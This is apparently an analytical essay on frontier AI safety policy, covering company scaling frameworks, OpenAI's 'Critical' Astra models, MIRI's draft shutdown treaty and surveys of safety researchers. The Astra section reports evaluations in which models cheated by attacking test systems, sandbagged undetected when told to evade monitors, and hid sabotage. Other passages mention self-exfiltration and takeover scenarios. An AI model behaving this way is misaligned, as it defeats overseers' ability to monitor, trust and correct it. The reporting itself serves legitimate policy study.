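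Others had taken the scaling policy at face value because Anthropic's staff told them to. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a critic recalled that employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push forward the state of the art. In almost every conversation, they told him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic and whose statements seemed to him consistent over time. Another participant disputed that exception, citing Karnofsky's *We're not ready* and a report he had written in favour of "if-then commitments", promises to take certain precautions if a model shows certain abilities. These are personal recollections, but they describe a real harm. People who might have campaigned for a law, or refused to work at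 Anthropic, may have relied on a promise that the company could cancel.

### Amodei's case for binding rules

Four months after Anthropic dropped its binding commitments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to impose binding rules on the whole industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes how the company's position had changed since 2023. At that time, he expected AI to create biological and autonomy risks but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first: SB 53, the RAISE Act and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. Developers would disclose their tests and report incidents, and legislators could later use this evidence to write precise rules.

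He concluded in June 2026 that the time for such rules had come. The abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised it substantial financial backing:

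- Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
- The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. In the essay Amodei also wants it to be able to reverse a release.
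- The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their models' weights, test their own security regularly and report serious incidents promptly.
- Legal protections would guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

This would turn part of the conditional pause into law and take the final decision away from the developer. It would also remove the competitive disadvantage Anthropic had complained of, at least among American companies, because every large developer would face the same tests. In 2024, Anthropic had resisted this kind of enforcement, which applies before any harm occurs. Amodei attributes the change to better evidence about the risks. That is plausible, but Anthropic has also just dropped its own binding commitment, so it has an interest in a law that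 restricts its rivals.

The power to block applies only to release. A company that failed the test could keep the model, go on training it and use it in its own research. Blocking release would stop a criminal from renting a dangerous model, but it would do less about loss of control or automated AI research, which are also on Amodei's list and can begin inside the company before any customer has access. He acknowledges that governments may need more aggressive measures, perhaps relatively soon, if the strongest systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but for now he does not want to "get ahead of ourselves". Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view that the critical threshold will be invisible in advance would think it too late to act at that point.

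Amodei confirms that political feasibility had shaped what Anthropic and other advocates asked for. He writes of the earlier transparency measures, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." In 2023, Leahy and Alfour had accused the safety community of asking in public for less than it thought necessary. Nothing in Amodei's essay suggests that he had secretly wanted a shutdown.

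### OpenAI reaches its "Critical" tier

OpenAI's framework contains the clearest promise to stop development that any large developer still had in the summer of 2026. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

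The wording gives OpenAI considerable discretion. It has to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it decides what is adequate. The general rule for Critical models is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but the rule sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, had already criticized the standard for the lower, High level as "super vague" and complained that nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, show that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more careful than the rival.

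OpenAI issued its first public warning on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out a Critical level of ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a larger slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which scores on a model's outputs shape its behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Staff were isolating training systems from the internet and extending automatic monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.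 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and it judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI initially restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also warned customers to expect the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

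Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. If "halt further development" means stopping all work on the model, OpenAI did not keep it, because some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August. If the promise took effect only when OpenAI made the formal designation, the company had already specified its new safeguards by then and did not have to halt anything. OpenAI can defend the narrower reading from the text, but a member of the public who read it in 2025 would probably have expected more. The two-week pause is also limited evidence for the framework. OpenAI dates it from the aftermath of the breach at Hugging Face, which involved a different model, so an accident prompted the pause at least as much as a test result did.

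The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other filters and on monitoring to catch the requests Astra did not refuse. When testers gave the models difficult tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, but one of the main protections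 was still weaker for Astra, the company's most dangerous model so far.

In November OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical. The UK government's AI Security Institute published its findings on both models on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Unlike an easier test that a model first passed in April, this one had no weakness planted by the institute for the models to find.

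Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. The institute switched off the public version's safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore do not measure how easily a customer could attack a real company. In the institute's view, they still support OpenAI's Critical rating, because they meet one of the two conditions in the framework, and they are a minimum estimate of what the models could do.

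OpenAI did not announce a new halt in response. It told the Guardian that the institute had tested a pre-launch version, and that OpenAI had then released the model with tighter protections and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The institute had no power to require more. Its report supports OpenAI's measurement of the danger, but because the institute tested the model with the safeguards switched off, the report does not show whether they were good enough for release.

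OpenAI did refuse to release one model that autumn, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This partly provides the independent checking that METR had wanted in 2023, though OpenAI started the programme voluntarily and more than two months after releasing its first Critical model.

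### How the objections of 2023 have fared

Campos's fear of a "white knight clause", by which companies would use their rivals' recklessness as a reason to exceed their own limits, looks prescient. Anthropic cited its rivals when it removed the limit altogether, so it never had to use its emergency exception. Google's and OpenAI's frameworks both now take other developers' behaviour into account, although OpenAI did not invoke its clause to release Astra.

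His complaint about undefined risk has also held up. OpenAI released a Critical model after judging for itself that it had "sufficiently" minimised the risk. An outsider can dispute a number much more easily than show that a company has failed to meet a standard that only the company can interpret.

The prediction that companies would never slow down for safety has proved less accurate. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable training for two weeks, kept its largest run on hold for longer and withheld a finished model, and it reported great cost and delay as a result. No law required it to do this, and its competitors carried on. This casts some doubt on Anthropic's argument that a company cannot sensibly hold back alone. But a delay of a few weeks demands little compared with the indefinite pause that METR had imagined, in which a developer waits for major scientific advances, and no company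 has yet faced that choice and stopped.

Governments turned voluntary standards into law, as Hubinger had forecast. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules. Campos had warned that politicians would choose the weakest version, and in the United States they came close. California and New York kept the duty to publish a plan and follow it, but left out the rule against releasing a model that is too dangerous. Europe kept a power to intervene. However, in its four announcements about Astra in August and September, OpenAI justified its decisions by citing its own framework and did not mention the European code.

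Christiano had thought it well over 90% likely that Anthropic's tests would give warning before an irreversible catastrophe. OpenAI's tests had the kind of success he expected when they gave warning of Astra's abilities before its release. They worked less well inside the company. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems had not received a Critical rating and was still in testing, when the framework's strictest rules did not yet apply. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach.

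## 2024 and 2025: the shutdown proposal as a book and a draft treaty

The Time article left open most details of the worldwide ban it proposed. By November 2025, Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI had filled them in with a draft treaty.

### From research to persuasion

MIRI began with nearly the opposite aim. Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He concluded that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Its last big research push started in 2017, and by the end of 2020 Soares had written that the push had "largely failed". Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post followed in April 2022 (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

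MIRI (2024) announced in January that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained that MIRI had become less hopeful about a technical solution and slightly more hopeful about a political one. Politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. The Time article had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer had opened a forum on AI by asking attendees for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought that policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but he knew of no plan with better odds. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later.

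Some of MIRI's staff disagreed. Lisa Thiergart added a dissent to the announcement, arguing that MIRI could contribute more through research, especially technical evidence for regulators, scientific advisers and decision makers in the labs. One reader pointed out that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and so few attempts are weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. Yudkowsky and Soares, who were more pessimistic than most of their colleagues, believed that people should find ways to enhance human minds before attempting technical alignment. A halt that lasted until then could be very long, and MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) of holding back frontier development "for a very long time".

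MIRI (2024) set out its approach to communications in May, under the heading "Shut it Down". It wanted to "shatter" the range of acceptable opinion rather than shift it. Its main audience was policymakers, and it neither expected nor thought it needed to convince a supermajority of the people they recognise as AI experts. It also claimed that many people at more pragmatic organisations privately agreed with it but published a watered-down message. Like Leahy and Alfour, who had made the same charge seven months earlier, MIRI gave no names or numbers.

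The strategy ruled out protests and any effort to make Yudkowsky more famous. MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson, but its planned book for general readers came out with Yudkowsky and Soares as authors. By the end of 2024, MIRI was setting up several new teams and had enough reserves to last about two years (MIRI, 2024).

### Four scenarios and an "Off Switch"

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* in May 2025. The paper presents the team's views rather than those of MIRI as a whole. It describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, rates the danger of each, and groups about 400 research questions under them.

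| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and global control | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
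| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers hold one another back by threatening to wreck rival projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, not the output of a model, and the top row makes their preferred option look better because it describes a halt that countries have already agreed on. Trying to impose a halt on an unwilling nuclear power would look more like the bottom row, where they rate the risk of war as high. They do list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, and "not a complete strategy", because somebody would still have to work out how to resume.

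The Off Switch is the machinery for carrying out the Halt. Barnett and Scher accepted that there was no consensus for stopping, so they mainly asked humanity to "preserve the option to halt". They divided a halt into three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. A short pause of months or years would follow, while diplomats and engineers prepared the third stage, a moratorium that might last for decades.

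People who oppose an immediate shutdown could support much of this, because tracking chips, testing models and planning for emergencies would also be useful under a conditional pause. But it is hard to know when to use the off switch. The agenda calls for research on tests and forecasts that would show when to act, and warns that a false alarm could be damaging and that responding too late could be fatal. If Yudkowsky was right in 2023 that nobody can see the critical threshold coming, an off switch will work only if people use it well before they have proof that it is needed.

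### What the draft treaty forbids

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025 and described the numbers in it as best guesses. The draft has fifteen articles, with commentary on each and comparisons with arms-control treaties.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, and approved methods only |
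| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a finished model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The draft treaty treats a limit on what models can do as preferable, but it caps training compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The cap is slightly below the compute used for the leading models of 2025, to allow for better algorithms. The separate limit on further training covers the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released many of these openly, so they could not be recalled, but a treaty could stop people from improving them much. A technical body could grant exemptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

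Limits on computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms would oblige inspectors to watch ever smaller clusters, as with Yudkowsky's falling cap. The authors put the shrinkage at about threefold a year. The draft starts with clusters of more than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip made by Nvidia. After three years of progress at that pace the equivalent figure would be

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6

or less than one chip, and inspectors would be looking for something that fits under a desk. The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across hidden sites, and more efficient AI chips. Some of this research would continue under supervision. The rest would become illegal to carry out, fund, publish or teach. Work on specific applications, such as diagnosis or drug discovery, could carry on if it did not make AI more capable in general.

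This ban is the harshest part of the proposal, and the authors call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". One American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, though the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The ban would also affect a large and open field. The authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that the leading conferences attract about 70,000 people.

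### Finding the chips and checking their use

Each country would have 120 days to place every cluster above the 16-chip limit in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and big data centres could stay where they were if inspectors had access. Inspectors would also monitor the factories that make AI chips, so that they could track each new chip from production to installation. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips.

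Large data centres are easy to find. One with 100,000 H100s uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and heat. Governments would look for smaller clusters through sales records, interviews with technicians, undercover operations and informers. Members would offer the informers asylum. According to the proposal, the search would become quite difficult below about 100 chips.

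Their own figures suggest that inspectors would have to find almost every smuggled chip. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If the authorities missed 1% of the lower figure and someone connected those 1,000 chips, the cluster could pass the forbidden threshold in about 12 days.

The draft permits inference (running a finished model) but not large-scale training, so once inspectors have located the chips, they have to establish what the chips are doing. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than inference does. If these measures did not give enough assurance, owners would have to switch the chips off. To enforce the research ban, American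 and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft has both countries run independent intelligence operations and forbids members to obstruct them. Verification in these two countries, where it matters most, would therefore depend more on spying than on inspections.

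### One training run under the rules

Suppose a French company wants to train a new general-purpose model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s. At the speed the authors assume, training would take about three and a half days.

1. The company has far more than 16 chips, so they must already be in a declared and monitored facility.
2. The run is thirty times the monitored threshold but less than a third of the forbidden one. The French government must report it in advance and give the technical body all the training code and supervised access to the data.
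3. American and Chinese inspectors come to the site and check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. Both must agree in writing before training starts, and either can demand changes.
4. During the run, the technical body may ask for copies of the unfinished model. It can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.
5. The technical body may then test the finished model, and can lower the thresholds for everybody if the model turns out to be more capable than expected.
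6. The company now wants to improve the model with another 2 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total would be only half the main limit, but this stage exceeds the limit on further training, so the company may not proceed.

The last step exposes an ambiguity in the article's lower limit. According to the commentary, the limit is meant for models that existed before the treaty, but the article as written also applies to new ones. The difference matters because developers now get many of their gains from the later stages of training.

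If the company used 16 hidden chips, the main run would take about seven months. With 1,000 hidden chips, it would take the same three and a half days as before, so the authorities would have to find the cluster before the run began. France would also have accepted American and Chinese vetoes over its AI industry without having a veto over theirs. The authors defend this arrangement as reflecting geopolitical reality.

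### Outsiders and the use of force

Countries that stayed out of the treaty would need special permission to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could have both under supervision. The authors count on this difference to attract reluctant governments, and they think the United States and China could bring in nearly every other state. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years.

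The draft's "Protective Actions" provisions allow a member to act on credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules. The member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military action. Members may take these actions against other members, non-members and countries that have left. Except in an emergency, they must first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and take no territory. Other members promise not to retaliate.

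| Element | Time article, 2023 | Draft agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | "Large" runs, with no figure | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Changes to the cap | Falls as algorithms improve | Adjustable; a research ban slows the improvement |
| Existing data centres | Shut down all the large ones | May run existing models under inspection |
| Chips | Track every GPU sold | Declare clusters above 16 H100s; track new AI chips from the factory |
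| Research | Not specified | Ban or supervise work towards more capable general AI |
| Military sites | No exemption | No exemption, but less intrusive checks |
| Use of force | Airstrike on a rogue data centre, even outside the agreement | Sabotage, seizure or military action, inside or outside the agreement |
| Nuclear risk | Accept some risk of a nuclear exchange | Not mentioned in the article on force |
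| End of the ban | No conditions | No date, but suggested conditions |

The policy on force has hardly changed, but the treaty adds a procedure for using it, and that procedure has gaps. A single member can attack on its own judgement, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so a nuclear-armed state that never joined could still retaliate. Such a state was the hardest case in the arguments of 2023.

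The legal basis is also thin. The proposal relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and extends it to pre-emptive action against a computer project. It cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of those targets had nuclear weapons. The proposal includes the caveat that a precedent shows only that states can do something, not that it will work.

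In other respects the treaty improves the case for a strike as a last resort. If the world's chips had already been counted, the chance that another project carries on, *c*, would be lower, and the attackers would have better evidence about what they were bombing.

The proposal's largest concession is letting people keep their existing AI. A ChatGPT customer might notice only that it had stopped improving. The concession depends on when the treaty is signed. The proposal stated in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence merely by running, and warned that a treaty signed after models could do so would need far more invasive controls. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten months after the draft appeared, and a treaty signed today on the 2025 terms would by default leave Astra in service.

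### How the treaty would start and end

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement "does not exist today". They sketch six stages by which it might arrive, as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation:

- The United States and China declare that they will not be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems, and they start tracking chips.
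- They set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports every year and notify each other of large training runs.
- They negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways of checking how chips are used.
- The full treaty takes effect.
- Researchers use the time to work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentration of power.
- The world builds superintelligence safely.

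Many incrementalists would welcome the first two stages, which would not stop any AI development. The sequence does not explain what would move governments from exchanging reports to shutting down frontier development in a huge industry. Its authors expect leaders to act once they understand the danger.

The treaty has no expiry date, but its members would review it every three years. A country could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a condition borrowed from earlier arms treaties. During those months it would have to surrender or disable its AI clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards if it resumed the forbidden work. A small state might comply, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States dismantling its chip industry to leave a treaty it no longer trusted.

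The authors also answer several objections to the proposal. Some people fear that chip monitoring would help authoritarian governments. The authors reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Others would rather have AI systems solve alignment during a short pause. The authors respond that early systems may be unable to do the work or may be too untrustworthy to be given it. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer to prepare for a halt lasting decades because governments can end a long halt early and may be unable to extend a short one.

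### The book and its critics

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025, two months before the draft treaty. The claim in the title applies only to a superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate worldwide halt, with international monitoring of chips, a ban on research that makes AI more capable, and action against rogue data centres. They ask journalists and ordinary citizens to press their leaders for this.

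Several reviewers who take the danger seriously thought the case for near-certain extinction was overstated or badly made. Collier's *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writings but "significantly less coherent", with premises they had not fully explained. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had helped write the AI 2027 forecast, was less certain of disaster than the authors and thought the AI's sudden leap in ability weakened their fictional scenario. LessWrong's *Book Review* agreed with the book, except that it would add "probably" before "dies".

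These complaints do not refute the policy, since people with much lower estimates of the risk may still want a halt. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, also objected to the remedy. He described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%, and put his own estimate in the lower part of that range. He wanted to pursue many technical and political measures at once, each of which would help a little, including ways to slow the period when AI systems begin to improve themselves. He considered the option to slow development extremely valuable, but he leaned slightly towards thinking that faster progress was good for the time being, partly because a shortage of chips would then restrain self-improvement more when it came.

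MacAskill worried that the book would draw people away from easier gains, or persuade them that everyone was doomed because a ban lasting decades would never happen. He also feared that it would encourage governments to centralise AI development in a way that helped someone seize power. One critic replied that the easier measures would not count as gains because they would probably leave the risk of AI takeover above 50%. That reply is convincing only to people whose estimate of the risk is already close to MIRI's, so this disagreement about policy does depend on the disagreement about risk.

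Rob Bensinger of MIRI had at first thought MacAskill was fairly content with the way things were going. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told him this was a straw man, and Bensinger accepted that he had misread MacAskill. He then argued that MacAskill agreed with MIRI on the points it cared about most: the situation was reckless, governments should monitor computing power, and the world might well need to slow down or stop. Bensinger cared much less about whether the risk was 20% or far higher. Shlegeris answered that MIRI had chosen to build the book around the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so it could not complain when reviewers addressed that claim.

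Both had a point. Bensinger's list supports having an off switch, and MIRI and its moderate critics are closer on that than their quarrels suggest. The list does not establish that governments should halt AI development now and keep it halted for decades. MacAskill remarked that a person could logically put the risk at 10% and still believe that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but that he knew nobody who did. The draft treaty makes almost exactly that argument to its readers, although the people who wrote it think catastrophe is much more likely.

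MacAskill also described a conversation from the previous year with someone who took the risk seriously and could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety. The potential donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that a stupid idea, and was annoyed to hear it. MacAskill guessed that the Time article was largely to blame. This is one person's account of one conversation, and his guess about the cause may be wrong, but it is a direct example of someone mistaking the shutdown position for the whole field's.

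### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter demand, the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". MIRI's draft treaty also makes expert agreement a condition for lifting its ban, but does not require public consent.

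The Statement set no limit on computing power, proposed no inspections or penalties, and did not say how far below superintelligence development would have to stop. Someone who believed that tests could find the stopping point might sign it and still support conditional pauses, while someone who agreed with Yudkowsky that the point cannot be detected would read it as a reason to halt frontier training at once. A signature is therefore evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, but not for a shutdown of the kind MIRI proposed.

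Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed, as they had signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023. Bengio by then led LawZero, a nonprofit that does safety research. Signatories from well outside the field included Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump, and Prince Harry. The most telling difference from 2023 was that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had signed the earlier statement, did not sign one that would forbid what their companies were trying to build. Their absence is easy to interpret, but it is harder to tell why a safety researcher on their staff did not sign. An employee may have disagreed with the new statement, worried about an employer's reaction or never heard from the organisers.

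## What surveys of safety researchers show

Unlike an open letter, a survey can include people who disagree with the letter's position. To show that most safety researchers held the incremental position, a survey would need a representative sample of the field and a question that makes respondents choose between halting development and continuing it with safeguards. No published study seems to have both.

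Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* predates the Time article. In October and November 2022, the research group wrote to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied. Respondents rated how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals. The results have played little part in the public argument because Rethink Priorities shared them only on request.

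### People who signed the pause letter

In spring 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) emailed 143 early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter. They chose the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly everyone with a link to MIT. Thirty-seven (26%) responded, and 21 of them gave interviews.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found that almost none of the signatories it interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the open letter calling for one. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. The interviewees signed to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, or to get the attention of regulators and the public. One did not want OpenAI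 to stop what it was doing, while another, James Koppel, opposed developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 because he thought even a 1% chance of extinction was too high.

Few of the signatories interviewed were safety researchers. They included professors of computer science, psychiatry and law, as well as company executives, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of. The interviews therefore tell us little about which policy safety researchers preferred, but they are a good reason not to treat a signature as an endorsement of the policy in the letter. The sample also excludes everyone who refused to sign, whether they opposed a pause or, like Yudkowsky, wanted much more than one.

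### 51 experts and 50 practices

The Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed a group much closer to the field. In June 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, published the views of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 55% of the 92 people invited. They chose the 92 for their publications, positions at relevant organisations and availability, so the sample was not random. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and none listed MIRI as an affiliation.

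The experts read 50 statements about what "AGI labs" such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should do, and rated their agreement with each. On average, 85.2% agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for dangerous-capability evaluations, outside audits, red teaming and four other practices. Non-response cannot explain such high agreement, because even if all 41 people who did not reply had opposed dangerous-capability evaluations, about 50 of the 92 people invited would still have supported them. The choice of whom to invite could have affected the results more than non-response could.

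One of the survey's 50 statements was that labs should "pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". It ranked 16th by average agreement, and Alaga and Schuett took their figure of 93% support from this survey. The pause is conditional on "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, so both someone who thinks the next model could kill everyone and someone who expects no model ever to be that dangerous can agree with the statement. The most disagreement, 16.2%, was over a statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones. That rule would restrict labs whether or not a model had failed a test, so the greater disagreement is some evidence that these experts preferred conditional limits.

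None of the 50 statements proposed that the labs stop altogether. A supporter of a shutdown who expects development to continue anyway has good reason to want it tested and audited, and could have agreed with all of them. The named respondents included Karnofsky, whose ideal policy that year was a global pause, and Stuart Russell, who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Both could have supported every practice on the list without contradicting those positions.

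### Interviews about the movement's mistakes

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. He looked for variety in opinion, background and seniority, and for people he could easily reach. He approached some of MIRI's staff, but none were available. He considered this a serious gap because many of his interviewees criticised MIRI.

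McLean asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes, but he did not ask everyone about a pause. Four people answered that some members of the community pushed views that were too extreme or weird. The complaints McLean reports include that Yudkowsky was too confident of disaster and that PauseAI's protests might put people off. Evan Hubinger criticised Conjecture, Connor Leahy's company, for opposing sensible proposals such as scaling policies because they did not go far enough. David Krueger thought the community was too timid and should be more willing to use phrases like "AI might take over".

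Three of the 17 respondents said campaigning for a pause was a mistake, while one supported a pause. When asked how the community might prevent a catastrophe, seven emphasized regulation, most often mandatory testing before release, and three wanted to slow development through red tape or a coordinated pause. Alex Turner would have preferred AI to develop more slowly on its own, but he opposed proposals for a pause, which he saw as a panicked response to dangers he considered baseless.

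McLean counted only the views that came up in conversation, and he warned that if three people held a view, the other fourteen had not necessarily rejected it. The three-to-one split is direct evidence that some safety experts thought calls for a halt were harmful, but it comes from only four people.

### A majority for pausing or slowing

In early 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that more than 60% of them agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development".

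AE Studio found nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, promised anonymity, and the company gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Nobody knows how many people saw the posts, so the response rate is unknown. The respondents included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, METR and Redwood Research, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. But most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more.

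One respondent, who doubted that they counted as an alignment researcher, had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money, and took part to earn it the donation. In the published data, they found that around 55% of respondents who had published a paper on alignment supported pausing or slowing, compared with around 75% of the rest. Berg, who co-wrote the survey, replied that only 7 of 124 participants had explicitly mentioned involvement with the camp and that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work. Newcomers therefore probably raised the overall level of support, but a majority of the published researchers also supported pausing or slowing.

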